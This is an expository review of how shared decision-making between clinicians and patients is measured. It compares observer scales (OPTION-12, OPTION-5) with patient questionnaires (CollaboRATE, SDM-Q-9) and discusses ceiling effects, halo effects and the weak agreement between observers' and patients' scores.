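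Comparisons between whole studies can also suggest patterns that do not exist among individual patients. In Bresser's review, studies with a larger share of female patients had higher OPTION-12 scores, which might suggest that clinicians involve women more. But Keij and colleagues, in *Patient Characteristics and the Extent to Which Clinicians Involve Patients*, pooled individual data on 1,614 patients from ten studies and found no association with gender. The pattern also disappeared in Bresser's data after adjustment for the setting and length of the consultation. Perhaps the specialties that see more women have longer visits or more decisions that suit discussion.

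### Do longer consultations help?

Many clinicians say they have no time to share decisions, and studies with longer consultations do report higher scores. It is harder to say how much of this is due to the time itself. Bresser estimated the relationship between consultation length and scores before and after adjusting for differences between the studies in care setting and in either the share of women (for OPTION-12) or the type of decision (for OPTION-5).

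| Difference in score for ten extra minutes | OPTION-12 | OPTION-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 3.2 points | 5.4 points |
| After adjustment | 0.9 points | 4.5 points |
| 95% confidence interval after adjustment | −1.6 to 3.4 | 1.6 to 7.5 |

On OPTION-12, most of the association between longer visits and higher scores disappears after adjustment. Studies in secondary care still scored almost 10 points higher than those in primary care, so longer visits may have scored better mainly because more of them were with specialists. On OPTION-5, by contrast, consultation length was still associated with scores after adjustment, and setting had no clear effect.

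This contrast is tentative because the adjusted analysis used 31 groups for OPTION-12 and only 18 for OPTION-5. The unadjusted estimate for OPTION-12, 3.2 points, lies within the adjusted confidence interval, so a real effect of that size remains possible. For OPTION-5, the adjusted difference between secondary and primary care was 21 points, with an interval from −7 to 50, which is too wide to rule out an effect of setting.

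Other evidence is mixed too. Couët and colleagues found higher scores in longer consultations in 8 of the 15 studies that examined length. Ubbink and colleagues found no effect of length among general practitioners, whose consultations averaged 13 minutes. This fits the idea that setting explains much of the relationship, but an effect of time is also harder to detect when nearly all the visits are short. In Braddock and colleagues' tapes, decisions were no more complete in longer visits.

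Even a strong correlation between visit length and shared decision-making would not show which causes the other. A urologist with half an hour has more opportunity to ask Mr de Vries about his fears, but asking also makes the visit longer. To find out whether extra time leads clinicians to share decisions more, researchers would have to give some clinicians longer appointments and compare their scores with those of clinicians whose appointments stayed the same length.

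### No clear improvement over the years

Bresser's review found no clear rise in scores over time, although policymakers and medical schools have promoted shared decision-making for much of the period that these studies cover. OPTION-12 studies from the period of the earlier review averaged 22.8, and later ones averaged 25.9, a difference that chance could explain. Scores rose by an estimated 0.28 points per year of publication, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.90. Over a decade, that could mean anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 9. Clinicians may have improved somewhat without the review detecting it, but a large improvement is unlikely.

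By contrast, OPTION-5 scores fell by about 2 points a year, although chance could just about explain this too. Among general practitioners, Ubbink and colleagues found an average score of 21.7 in studies published before 2012 and 18.7 in those from 2013 onwards. These small declines probably reflect which consultations researchers chose to record more than doctors getting worse at sharing decisions.

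Measuring similar practices twice is a better way to detect change. Ubbink and colleagues include one such study, in which Meijers and colleagues compared general practitioners' scores in 2007 and 2015 and found a significant increase. One study cannot establish a general trend, but this one shows why flat averages across very different studies are weak evidence that nothing has changed.

### What clinicians most often leave out

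In several countries, clinicians hardly ever ask patients how involved they want to be. In the Peruvian recordings, every visit scored 0 on this item, and only two physicians scored any points for asking how the patient liked to receive information. Raters also saw these two behaviours least often in the Italian multiple sclerosis consultations. In Braddock and colleagues' tapes, the patient's role came up in 5.9% of decisions.

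When a doctor makes the final choice without ever asking whether the patient wants that, the doctor can only guess, so the consultation may not reflect the patient's wishes.

Clinicians do better at pointing out that something needs a decision, which was among the highest-scoring items in both Peru and Italy. But a clinician can earn points for this on OPTION-12 just by drawing attention to a problem. *Choice awareness* also requires telling patients that they have a say in solving it. Kunneman and colleagues (2018) reported in *Fostering Choice Awareness for Shared Decision Making* that clinicians did nothing to foster it in 47% of visits. Montori and colleagues point out that the video recordings of these visits came from trials of tools for shared decision-making. Clinicians in ordinary practice, where such tools are less common, may well omit the step more often.

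*Shared decision making in consultations for hypertension*, an interview and observation study in general practice, found that many patients did not know they had a choice about treating their blood pressure, including the option of no treatment, though several understood that taking statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) was up to them. The structure of the visits made this worse, because patients spoke mostly to answer requests for information.

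Telling patients that they have a choice may not be enough to make them feel much more involved. In the video experiment by Pieterse and colleagues, viewers who saw the doctor say explicitly that there was a choice rated their room for involvement at 5.2 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for the others. All the viewers heard about two treatments, so most may have realized anyway that there was a choice. Saying so could matter more in a real visit where the doctor mentions only one treatment. Kunneman and colleagues found, according to Bresser, that clinicians who made patients aware of having a choice also shared the rest of the decision better, but these clinicians may simply have been better communicators.

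Studies differ widely on how often doctors check whether the patient has understood. Checking was the rarest element in Braddock and colleagues' American tapes, but one of the behaviours that raters saw most often in the Italian consultations. The Italian doctors were discussing a serious chronic disease, whereas more than half of the American decisions were basic, such as arranging a follow-up appointment. But the American doctors checked in only 6.9% of complex decisions, so the type of decision cannot explain the whole difference.

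Whether patients' preferences are missing depends on what one counts. Montori and colleagues had two coders note each occurrence of the four steps in 100 American primary care visits by patients with type 2 diabetes. They found 485 steps, and the most common was a statement of the patient's preference or desire:

| Step | Number of occurrences in 100 visits |
|---|---|
| Statement of the patient's preference | 177 |
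| Information about the options | 137 |
| Choice awareness | 89 |
| Decision | 82 |

This can be consistent with the low OPTION scores, because OPTION rates what the clinician does. A patient who says "I don't want to inject myself at work" has stated a preference, even if the doctor didn't ask for it and carries on as before. Patients may thus express their wishes fairly often while clinicians rarely ask about them.

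Montori and colleagues also found at least one of their four forms of shared decision-making in 86 of the 100 visits. Weighing alternatives, one of those forms, made up only a third of the instances. The four steps occurred in the expected order in at most 16 visits.

These figures are consistent with the low scores, because it is easier for a visit to count as one where doctor and patient worked on a problem together than to score well on how the doctor involved the patient. In 14 visits, the coders found some of the four steps but no form of shared decision-making, so a doctor can go through steps on the list without working anything out with the patient. Still, the figures suggest that a clinician who objects to a low OPTION score with "but I already do this" may be describing something real that the scale misses.

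### Where scores are higher

Some recent studies report scores well above the averages. *Decision Making about Localized Esophageal Cancer Treatment* (Van de Water, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 40.1 on OPTION-12 among 20 Dutch clinicians, mostly surgeons and radiation oncologists. Patients can have chemoradiotherapy followed by surgery, which offers the best chance of a cure, with up to half alive after five years, but leaves many with lasting trouble with eating and reflux. They can instead have a higher dose of chemoradiotherapy without surgery, which avoids those problems, but only about 15% survive.

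The patients in these consultations were actors. This makes the clinicians easier to compare, since each met almost the same case, a 76-year-old man. But it also makes the score hard to compare with Bresser's averages, which exclude simulated patients. The consultations lasted 34 minutes on average, and the clinicians knew they were in research on how they inform patients about treatment outcomes.

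The raters also left out the twelfth item, on reviewing the decision later, because patients at this stage usually still have to see other specialists. Keeping the item and giving everyone a 0 would have been unfair to the clinicians, but it would have lowered the average to about 37, so how raters adapt the scale can change the score by a few points.

Clinicians can also steer patients a good deal in consultations that score 40. All 20 clinicians started with the standard treatment, chemoradiotherapy followed by surgery, and discussed it at length. Most didn't bring up other options until at least halfway through the consultation, and said less about them. Five never mentioned chemoradiotherapy without surgery, and one discussed only the standard treatment. None asked how involved the patient wanted to be. Van de Water and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may have good medical reasons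 to prefer surgery, given the difference in survival. But a patient who cares more about being able to eat normally than about the best odds of survival might not realize that this preference could change the decision.

Kidney clinics have produced high scores with real patients. Van Dulmen, Roodbeen and colleagues (2022), in *Practices and perspectives of patients and healthcare professionals on shared decision-making*, found an average of 51 on OPTION-5 in 29 Dutch consultations. This is about the score a clinician would get for moderate effort on every item, and it is close to the average of 47 that Bresser found for kidney disease. Decisions about dialysis suit the scale unusually well because the alternatives are distinct and affect the patient's daily life in obvious ways.

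*Visual decision aids to support communication and shared decision-making* (2024) reports an average OPTION-5 score of 46 for 35 visits about kidney disease or osteoarthritis. Clinicians again scored highest for pointing out that there are options (2.6 out of 4) and lowest for offering support in thinking them over (1.2). Kidney clinicians scored higher than those treating osteoarthritis. Their visits were also longer, averaging 42 minutes compared with 12, but the two groups had very different starting points in using the decision aids, so the difference in score may have little to do with time. The clinicians had visual decision aids to work with, so the score does not describe usual care.

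These results show that clinicians can score 40 or 50 on OPTION in real consultations, at least when the decision has clear alternatives and they have enough time to discuss them. This makes it difficult to argue that the scale's standard is impossible to meet. But nobody has shown that a general practitioner with ten minutes and three problems to deal with can reach the same scores.

### Volunteers who know they are being recorded

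Doctors and patients usually have to consent to being recorded, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. A doctor who is proud of how they talk to patients probably has less reason to refuse than one who hurries through appointments. Bresser's averages also include the usual-care groups from trials, whose clinicians were willing to take part in research on shared decision-making. Both kinds of selection would make the published scores higher than those in ordinary practice.

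Being recorded may also change how people behave. Braddock and colleagues knew of no evidence that taping affected communication, but thought that any effect would be to increase discussion of decisions. Their own tapes are less vulnerable to this problem than most, because the doctors had agreed to a study of communication but did not know that anyone would later examine how they made decisions.

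Montori and colleagues likewise regard the diabetes visits they studied as a best case for the usual four steps, because the clinicians were being filmed in a trial and, in about two-thirds of the visits, had a conversation aid meant to prompt those steps. Yet the steps rarely came in the expected order.

But doctors who feel watched don't necessarily share more decisions with patients. Participants in the hypertension study knew that it was about choices, and a clinically trained observer sat in on the visits. The paper notes that this may have led clinicians to involve patients more, or to treat more. A doctor who wants to look competent in front of a colleague might focus on lowering the patient's blood pressure to the recommended level, and be less likely to ask whether the patient wants another pill.

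Researchers may also choose clinics where they suspect that doctors share few decisions, which would lower the averages, or university hospitals with an interest in the subject, which would raise them. Most of the studies come from high-income countries. In the Peruvian study, researchers filmed consecutive patients, which reduces the selection of patients but not of doctors. Their average score was 14.3, well below the pooled average. More selective studies might overstate the scores, but the gap could just as well reflect differences between health systems.

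On balance, selection and recording probably raise the scores, so ordinary consultations may score somewhat below 25 on OPTION-12. Nobody knows by how much, because measuring the difference would require scoring consultations recorded without the doctors' and patients' knowledge.

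## What patients report after the consultation

Patients can rate a consultation on a short form before going home, so nobody has to record it. This costs far less than training two raters and gives the doctor less reason to behave differently. Patients give much more favourable ratings than the trained raters gave the recorded consultations.

### Three questions about effort

CollaboRATE asks the patient how much effort was made:

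1. to help you understand your health issues
2. to listen to what you care about most in relation to them
3. to include what matters most to you in choosing what to do next

The patient answers each question on a scale from 0 ("no effort was made") to 9 ("every effort was made"). In *The Psychometric Properties of CollaboRATE*, Barr, Thompson and colleagues (2014) also tried a version with five possible answers, which worked about equally well.

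CollaboRATE's developers point out that earlier questionnaires all ask about a "decision", although patients do not always realize that there was one. CollaboRATE avoids the word, so clinics can use it after any visit. But it doesn't ask about options. Suppose the urologist explains the tumour clearly, listens to Mr de Vries's fear of living with cancer, and recommends surgery for that reason without mentioning that they could monitor the tumour instead. Mr de Vries could honestly give the top score of 9 on all three questions, even though he only agreed to the operation.

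There are two ways to score the answers. The mean score uses all of them:

CollaboRATE mean score = (sum of the three answers / 27) × 100, averaged over patients

The top score is the percentage of patients who answer 9 to all three questions. *Scoring collaboRATE*, the developers' guide, strongly recommends the top score because it is easier to interpret and can detect differences between clinicians and clinics.

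The two methods can rank the same doctors in opposite orders. Here are five invented patients who each see two urologists:

| Patient | Answers for urologist A | Score | Answers for urologist B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 9, 9 | 100 | 9, 9, 8 | 96.3 |
| 2 | 9, 9, 9 | 100 | 9, 8, 9 | 96.3 |
| 3 | 9, 9, 9 | 100 | 8, 9, 9 | 96.3 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 2 | 33.3 | 8, 8, 8 | 88.9 |
| 5 | 3, 2, 1 | 22.2 | 9, 9, 9 | 100 |
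| **Mean score** | | **71.1** | | **95.6** |
| **Top score** | | **60%** | | **20%** |

The mean score reflects the fact that urologist A let two patients down badly and urologist B let nobody down. The top score rates A much higher than B because it treats an 8 the same as a 0. The mean's weakness is that if nearly everyone answers 8 or 9, the averages of quite different clinics may be only a few points apart.

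The other common questionnaire, SDM-Q-9, has nine statements about a particular decision. They follow the steps of shared decision-making fairly closely, including statements that the doctor made clear that a decision was needed, described different options and asked which one the patient preferred. The patient marks each on a six-point scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree", and researchers convert the total to a score from 0 to 100. *Use of the 9-item Shared Decision Making Questionnaire* (Doherr, Christalle and colleagues, 2017) describes it as reliable and well accepted. If the urologist never mentioned monitoring, Mr de Vries should disagree with the statement about options, so SDM-Q-9 has a better chance of detecting an endorsement, though this still depends on his noticing that something was missing.

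### Six animated consultations

To find out whether CollaboRATE scores depend on what a doctor does, Barr, Thompson and colleagues made six animated consultations about a slipped disc. The consultations varied in whether the doctor explained the problem thoroughly, asked about the patient's preferences, and built those preferences into the decision. The researchers left out the two combinations in which the doctor used preferences without asking about them. They recruited American adults online, randomly assigned each to one consultation, and asked them to imagine being the patient. Of the 2,026 people who finished the survey, the researchers excluded a third for finishing too quickly to have taken it seriously, which left 1,341.

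| Components included | CollaboRATE mean score | CollaboRATE top score | SDM-Q-9 mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 4.9% | 37.1 |
| One | 69.6 | 17.9% | 63.2 |
| Two | 82.0 | 31.1% | 75.1 |
| All three | 85.8 | 39.9% | 82.0 |

CollaboRATE scores clearly depend on the doctor's behaviour. But viewers gave 46 out of 100 to a doctor who did none of the three things in a consultation of just over two minutes, so a clinic that averages 50 is doing very badly.

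The scale is also much better at telling bad from fair than fair from good. The first component added almost 24 points, the second 12, and the third less than 4. Viewers' scores had a standard deviation of about 20.8 in the last two groups, so a clinic that moved from two components to three in every consultation would need roughly this many forms before the change, and as many after it, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

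15.7 × (20.8 / 3.8)² ≈ 470

For SDM-Q-9, the same calculation gives about 115, because its score rises by 6.9 points at that stage and varies slightly less between viewers.

CollaboRATE scores did not differ significantly between the two consultations that included two components. In one, the doctor explained the problem and asked about the patient's preferences but did not use them. In the other, the doctor asked about preferences and used them but explained little. A clinic therefore cannot tell from the total score whether doctors used patients' preferences in the decision, which they must do for the decision to be shared.

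The better consultations were also longer, up to almost nine minutes, and Barr, Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that viewers may have scored them higher for their length. Length probably isn't the main explanation, because one of the two-component consultations was three minutes longer than the other and did not score significantly better.

Some viewers came back a week or two later to rate the opposite extreme. The 29 who first saw the bare consultation, in which the doctor did nothing, gave it an average of 38.0 and later gave the complete one 78.9. The 33 who saw them in the other order gave the complete consultation 82.2 and the bare one 66.3. The bare consultation scored 28 points higher among people who had already seen the complete one. The groups are small, but the gap is too large to put down to chance. People may have carried over some of their first impression. If so, a patient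 who has liked a doctor for ten years may well rate one hurried visit higher because of it.

The experiment can't show how real patients use the scale. The viewers were not in pain, did not depend on the doctor and would never see the doctor again, so they could criticize freely. Barr, Thompson and colleagues did not test for a ceiling effect, because they had chosen how many of the consultations would be good.

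### Scores from real clinics

Real patients give much higher scores, at least in the United States. The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet*, a review of CollaboRATE by an organization that assesses healthcare quality measures, reports top scores for two sets of medical groups. Top scores averaged 72% across three groups in New Hampshire, California and Massachusetts, with about 6,000 completed forms. In a larger survey of 153 Californian groups, with about 31,000 forms, they averaged 60% and ranged from 36% to 75%.

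Only 40% of viewers gave the top score to the doctor in the animated consultations who included every component of shared decision-making. If real patients answered as the viewers did, no clinic could expect to do much better than that, yet the Californian groups averaged 60%. Their doctors are unlikely to have outdone the script, since raters rarely find all those components in recordings of real consultations. Patients probably judge their own doctor more kindly than a cartoon doctor. These figures make it hard to defend reading the top score as the proportion of patients who experienced "gold standard" shared decision-making, which is how *Scoring collaboRATE* describes it.

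European top scores are lower. Hahlweg, Zeh and colleagues (2025), in *Translation and Psychometric Evaluation in Cancer Care of the German Version*, surveyed 1,703 cancer patients at a German university hospital and found a top score of 28.9%. But the mean score was 82.9, close to the score American viewers gave the complete animated consultation. The German patients also rated their care in the department as a whole, not one visit, and some people are reluctant to say that anyone made "every effort". The difference in top scores therefore doesn't establish that American doctors share twice as many decisions as German ones.

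Researchers in the Netherlands gave patients both questionnaires. Ubbink, van Asbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of the CollaboRATE and SDM-Q-9 questionnaires*, combined five studies with 442 patients from four hospitals:

| | CollaboRATE | SDM-Q-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Median score | 88.9 | 80.0 |
| Patients with the highest possible score | 37.5% | 17% |

A patient who answers 8 to all three CollaboRATE questions gets the median score of 88.9. CollaboRATE scores were on average 12.5 points higher than SDM-Q-9 scores, so a hospital that switched from CollaboRATE to SDM-Q-9 would appear to get worse even if care hadn't changed. The correlation between the two was only 0.53, so they often rank patients' experiences differently.

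Both questionnaires have a ceiling effect, and CollaboRATE's is stronger. Part of the difference arises because it is easier to give the highest answer to CollaboRATE's three questions than to SDM-Q-9's nine. The 17% for SDM-Q-9 may also be too low. In the same study, the upper quartile of SDM-Q-9 scores is 100, which would mean that at least a quarter of the patients gave full marks, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

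Patients may also fail to separate shared decision-making from their general opinion of the doctor, a problem researchers call a *halo effect*. In the US health service for veterans, CollaboRATE correlated strongly with overall satisfaction (0.74 for inpatients and 0.81 for outpatients), according to the National Quality Forum's worksheet. In the German sample, CollaboRATE correlated about as strongly with satisfaction (0.46) as with SDM-Q-9 (0.47), although this comparison puts CollaboRATE at a slight disadvantage because the SDM-Q-9 answers were about one particular visit.

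Satisfaction and shared decision-making should correlate to some extent, because people like it when doctors listen to them. The close agreement between answers to CollaboRATE's three questions is harder to explain. Among the veterans, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to different questions go together and has a maximum of 1, was 0.96 for inpatients and 0.97 for outpatients. One would expect the answers to differ more often, because a doctor can explain things well and still be a poor listener. One of the National Quality Forum's reviewers remarked that such a high figure might mean that patients find the questions redundant.

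### Asking patients to think first

Kunneman, LaVecchia and colleagues (2019), in *Reflecting on shared decision making*, tested whether patients would give more discriminating answers if they had to stop and think. Their first experiment took place in an endocrinology department at the Mayo Clinic. Only 43 of 107 patients and companions could remember an appointment in the past month with an important health decision, and each of them filled in one of three forms. On the ordinary form, 10 of 16 people (63%) gave the top score. The other two forms had an open question before each rating, such as which efforts had helped them understand their health issues, and 11 of 27 people (41%) gave the top score. That is 22 points lower, but groups this small will fairly often differ by that much through chance alone.

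Before the second experiment, the researchers asked a few patients to think aloud while they answered. The word "efforts" confused them, and they mostly described what the clinician was like ("He is always so nice"). After the first rating, they seemed to know what number they would give next and used the open question to justify it.

Kunneman and colleagues therefore wrote new questions and put them all before the first rating. They asked what had gone well in the conversation, what could have been better, whether the clinician understood the patient's situation, what the plan was and why it made sense. They randomly assigned 212 patients at clinics in Florida to this form or plain CollaboRATE. The share of patients giving the top score was 81% without the questions and 82% with them. The counts in the paper, 87 of 109 patients and 77 of 103, give 80% and 75%, presumably because the published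 percentages leave out incomplete forms. Either way, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The patients' written comments are more informative than their scores. When asked what had gone well, about a third left the space blank or wrote something like "Everything". Others praised the clinician's character, and about half commented on the care or the communication. Only four complained, and one of them wrote "Wish there was a magic pill". On average, patients rated how much sense their plan made at 9.7 out of 10. Most of those who gave a reason said they understood the thinking behind the plan, but about a third gave an emotional reason, such as "I believe in my doctor's advice. I believe in him."

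That patient may have had an excellent doctor and a sensible plan, but a reason for endorsing a recommendation does not show whether the patient compared it with any alternative. CollaboRATE cannot distinguish this patient from one who weighed three options and chose the second.

Kunneman and colleagues concluded that their findings were a reason to hesitate before calling for wide use of CollaboRATE. They also allow that the patients may have had very good care, in which case the high scores were correct and patients had no reason to lower them after reflection. They could not check this because they did not record the visits in the second experiment. A better test would use clinics where observers have already found both good and poor consultations, to find out whether reflection lowers the ratings of only the poor ones.

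### CollaboRATE as an official quality measure

The developers also proposed CollaboRATE as an official measure (NQF 3227) for comparing American medical practices. Insurers can use such measures to decide how much to pay, so the scores matter more in this use than in research.

The scores hardly differ between practices. Only 1.2% of the variation in the Californian answers was between medical groups (an ICC of 0.012), and the rest was between patients of the same group. A group's score is still usable if enough patients contribute to it. Its reliability, the share of the variation between groups' scores that reflects real differences, depends on the number of forms *n*:

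reliability = (n × ICC) / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

With 25 forms, the minimum in *Scoring collaboRATE*, reliability is about 0.23, so more than three-quarters of the differences between practices would be noise. With 200 forms, reliability is 0.71, which is usually considered acceptable.

A National Quality Forum committee voted 14 to 4 in June 2019 to recommend the measure for endorsement. According to the meeting summary, *Patient Experience and Function Standing Committee* (2019), the members accepted 25 patients as a minimum but preferred 200. They worried that the measure had no strong link to health outcomes and could lead to worse care if patients wanted treatments backed by poor evidence.

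The American College of Physicians (ACP) came to the opposite conclusion in *CollaboRATE Shared Decision Making Score* (2021), which does not support the measure because of its "uncertain validity". This is partly because patients may give lower scores when they disagree with the doctor about treatment. If so, a doctor who talks a patient out of a useless antibiotic could score lower than one whose patients readily agree. ACP also objects that the data come from surgery and do not carry over to general internal medicine. This is less convincing, since the Californian survey covered both primary and specialist care. But ACP's suggestion that the measure best suits preference-sensitive care seems right.

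It is unclear whether CollaboRATE is endorsed today. The National Quality Forum's *Patient Experience and Function Spring 2019 Review Cycle* (2019) reports that the recommendation went to another committee for a final vote that October. According to the National Quality Forum's *Measuring Performance*, Battelle, a research organization, took over the endorsement work in March 2023. CMS requires a new review every five years, so an endorsement from 2019 would have been due for renewal around 2024.

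### More than a hundred instruments

CollaboRATE and SDM-Q-9 have many alternatives, but none with clearly better evidence. Hoffman, Lawday and colleagues (2026), in *The quality of instruments to assess the process of shared decision making*, found 105 instruments, including observer scales as well as questionnaires. Of these, 61 were new since the 2018 review by Gärtner, Bomhof-Roordink and colleagues, which theirs updates. Of those 61, most were for patients to fill in, and more than half were translations or revisions of existing instruments.

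Hoffman and colleagues judged each instrument on several properties, such as whether its questions cover what they should (content validity) and whether people give the same answers when they fill it in again (test–retest reliability). No instrument had sufficient evidence of measurement quality on every property. In many cases nobody has done the necessary studies, or done them well enough, so some of the instruments may still be good.

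The gaps are mostly in the properties that are harder to test. Of the results for internal consistency, which Cronbach's alpha measures, 72% were positive. But 54% of the results for content validity were negative or unclear, as were 58% of those for test–retest reliability. Testing internal consistency takes only one round of completed forms, whereas content validity requires interviews with patients and test–retest reliability requires a second round. Good internal consistency is also the least reassuring of the three, since patients who give every question the same high mark out of goodwill produce excellent internal consistency. Hoffman and colleagues recommend that the field agree internationally on a few preferred instruments and test those properly.

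## When observer, patient and clinician rate the same consultation

Most of the low observer scores and high patient scores come from different consultations, so the patients who filled in questionnaires may have had better doctors than the patients whose visits researchers recorded. Studies that collect both scores for the same visit can rule this out.

### One visit, three scores

Osse, Gontijo-Santos Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Decision-Making (SDM) for Female SUI*, followed 124 women in Canada, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands who saw a gynaecologist or urologist about stress urinary incontinence (leaking urine when coughing or exercising). Pelvic floor exercises had not helped them enough, and they could choose one of several treatments or none. Raters scored recordings of the visits with OPTION-5, the women filled in SDM-Q-9, and the 18 physicians filled in SDM-Q-Doc.

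The average observer score was 42, while the median was 87 for patients and 82 for physicians. This gap alone doesn't show that anyone overrated the visits, because a score of 50 may not mean the same thing on different scales. But if patients and observers were measuring the same thing, they should still agree on which visits were better.

Patients' scores hardly rose with observers' scores. For every ten additional points on OPTION-5, the observers' scale, patients' SDM-Q-9 scores were only 0.7 points higher (confidence interval −0.9 to 2.2). Physicians' own scores followed the observers' more closely, rising by 4.8 points (2.4 to 7.3) for every ten.

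Osse and colleagues also asked the women who had made the decision:

| Who decided, according to the patient | Average OPTION-5 score | Median SDM-Q-9 score |
|---|---|---|
| The patient, with information from the physician ("informative") | 44.4 | 86.7 |
| Both together ("shared") | 38.6 | 91.1 |
| The physician ("paternalistic") | 31.7 | 73.3 |

Observers found more shared decision-making in the visits that patients called informative than in those they called shared. The difference was 5.3 points (0.9 to 9.6) after adjusting for some patients having the same physician. This can happen because OPTION-5 does not measure who makes the final choice. A physician who explains every treatment carefully and then says "it's up to you" can score well, and the patient will truthfully report that she decided.

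The nine women who said the physician had decided gave the lowest SDM-Q-9 scores, and their visits also had the lowest observer scores. The group is very small, but this agreement suggests that patients notice when someone else makes the decision.

### How weak the link is in other studies

For *Patients' and Observers' Perceptions of Involvement Differ* (2011), Kasper, Heesen and colleagues filmed 76 consultations in Hamburg about immunotherapy for multiple sclerosis. Observers gave an average OPTION-12 score of 30. Patients gave an average of 2.4 out of 3 on an older version of the patient questionnaire, equivalent to 80 out of 100. The correlation between the observers' and patients' scores was −0.01. They did not agree even on single items about the same behaviour, such as whether the doctor gave the patient a chance to ask questions (−0.04) or went through the pros and cons (−0.06).

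*Shared decision making in pharmacotherapy decisions, perceived by patients with bipolar disorder* (Verwijmeren and Grootens, 2018) found much the same in Dutch outpatient clinics. Observer scores averaged 34.6 and patient scores 77.5, with a correlation of 0.08. *Comparing the nine-item Shared Decision-Making Questionnaire to the OPTION Scale* (2015) attempted to validate SDM-Q-9 in German outpatient care. The correlation among 63 patients of 21 physicians was 0.19, which could be due to chance. In *Shared decision-making performance of general practice residents*, the correlation was 0.21 and only just significant.

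These four correlations average about 0.12. Squaring this gives 0.014, so observers' scores explain between 1% and 2% of the variation in patients' scores.

Both kinds of score contain random error, which weakens any correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

Measurement error can't easily explain a correlation as low as 0.12, even though the raters in the German study agreed less well than they should have and *Reliability testing of patient reported measurement instruments of Shared Decision Making* (2025) notes that the few earlier studies to repeat such questionnaires found poor reliability. If the true correlation were 0.6 and OPTION had a reliability of 0.7, the patient questionnaire would need a reliability of about 0.06 to produce that figure, and a score that noisy could not correlate above roughly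 0.24 with anything. Yet in Verwijmeren and Grootens's study, SDM-Q-9 had a correlation of 0.52 with patients' confidence in their ability to make decisions. Patients' answers evidently measure something largely unrelated to what observers score.

Similarity among the consultations is a better partial explanation. Only four physicians took part in the Hamburg study, and their average scores ranged from 27.5 to 37.5. Patients may miss differences of that size but notice larger ones. In *Impact of a Decision Aid on Perceptions of Shared Decision-Making*, a study of 34 consultations about shoulder pain, observer scores rose from 10.5 to 22.7 out of 48 after a decision aid was introduced, and patients' SDM-Q-9 scores rose from 22.2 to 30.6 out of 45. On 100-point scales, patients' scores rose about 7 points for every 10-point rise in observers' scores, roughly ten times the rate among the women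 with incontinence. There was no control group, and patients may have been responding to the aid itself. Still, the result fits the experiment with animated consultations, where viewers easily told a very poor doctor from a good one. A questionnaire might therefore detect a big change in a clinic but be nearly useless for ranking that clinic's ordinary visits.

### Clinicians know what they did, up to a point

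Clinicians' ratings of a visit are usually closer than patients' ratings to the observers'. Among the general practice residents, the correlation with observers' ratings was 0.51, compared with 0.21 for their patients. In the 105 visits covered by *Direct-Observation Cohort Study of Shared Decision Making in a Primary Care Clinic*, both patients and physicians reported more sharing than observers found, but the physicians were more accurate. This makes sense because OPTION scores the clinician's own behaviour.

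Clinicians' general descriptions of themselves are much less informative. Driever, Stiggelbout and Brand (2022), in *Do consultants do what they say they do?*, filmed 727 consultations with 41 consultants at a Dutch hospital. In an earlier survey, 16 of these consultants had said that they usually shared decisions, 14 that they usually decided themselves, and 11 that they usually left the decision to the patient. The three groups' average OPTION-5 scores were 18.9, 15.0 and 15.6, respectively. After the researchers accounted for each consultant having many visits in the sample, the differences between the groups could have been due to chance.

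Driever and colleagues call the consultants "unconsciously incompetent" in shared decision-making. That seems fair for those who say they share decisions and then average 19 out of 100, but a little harsh on the rest, since the survey asked who usually decides, not how they reach the decision. The adjusted results are also compatible with a real difference of up to about 7 points between consultants who said they shared decisions and those who said they decided themselves. And a surgeon who claims to share decisions may be thinking mainly of operations, while the recordings also included decisions about tests and follow-up, which scored 6 and 10 points lower than decisions about treatment.

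In *Patients' preferred and perceived decision-making roles, and observed patient involvement*, Driever, Stiggelbout and Brand (2022) also asked this hospital's patients how their decisions had been made. Osse and colleagues report that most patients perceived their decisions as shared, even though the observers' average score was only 16.8.

When the question is who decided, doctors and patients can report similar totals and still disagree about individual cases. In *Clinical Decision-Making During Psychiatric Ward Rounds*, 37 of 62 patients said that they had taken part in the important decisions, and doctors said this of 34. But doctor and patient gave matching answers in only 29 of the 62 cases (47%), when chance alone would have produced about 51%:

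kappa = (0.47 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ −0.08

A hospital that compared only the totals would conclude that its doctors and patients saw things the same way.

### Why patients and observers disagree

One common explanation is that patients are grateful or loyal and mark their doctor generously. Satisfaction scores are high: the women with incontinence gave a median of 10 out of 10, and only four gave less than 8. Williams, Edwards and colleagues (2019), in *Ability of observer and self-report measures to capture shared decision-making*, suspected a halo effect in two Welsh hospital teams, one for breast cancer and one for patients approaching dialysis. Nearly all the patients answered yes to all three questions about whether they had discussed the options, the risks and benefits, and what mattered to them. Most of this praise was probably deserved, because the teams had trained in shared decision-making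 and were unusually good at it. Observers gave them average OPTION-5 scores of 83 and 67. But the patient questionnaire did not detect this 16-point difference between the teams.

There is little evidence that loyalty in particular raises patients' scores. If loyalty builds up over time, patients who have seen the same clinician for years should give higher scores. Verwijmeren and Grootens found no such pattern (the correlation was −0.09), but this was not a strong test because about 80% of their patients had been with the clinician for less than five years.

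Patients may also give high marks because they don't know what was missing. For *Assessing patients' participation and quality of decision-making*, Entwistle, Watt and colleagues (2004) had 74 patients fill in questionnaires about their consultations and then explain their answers. People who ticked the same answer gave quite different reasons, some of which did not fit the usual interpretation of that answer. Their opinion of a decision depended partly on what they thought the alternative was. If Mr de Vries believes the only alternative to surgery is to let a cancer grow unchecked, he will be very happy with the decision to operate.

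Verwijmeren and Grootens likewise suggest that patients don't realize the conversation could have been better. When they asked patients to compare the visit with earlier ones, 82% said the doctor had behaved as usual. A patient who has only ever received recommendations has little reason to rate such a visit poorly. Conversely, *Association of Preferences for Participation in Decision-making With Care Satisfaction* reports that hospital patients who wanted more say in decisions were less satisfied and trusted their physicians less, perhaps because they expected more. If so, a campaign that teaches patients to expect a choice could lower a hospital's ratings even if its doctors behave no differently.

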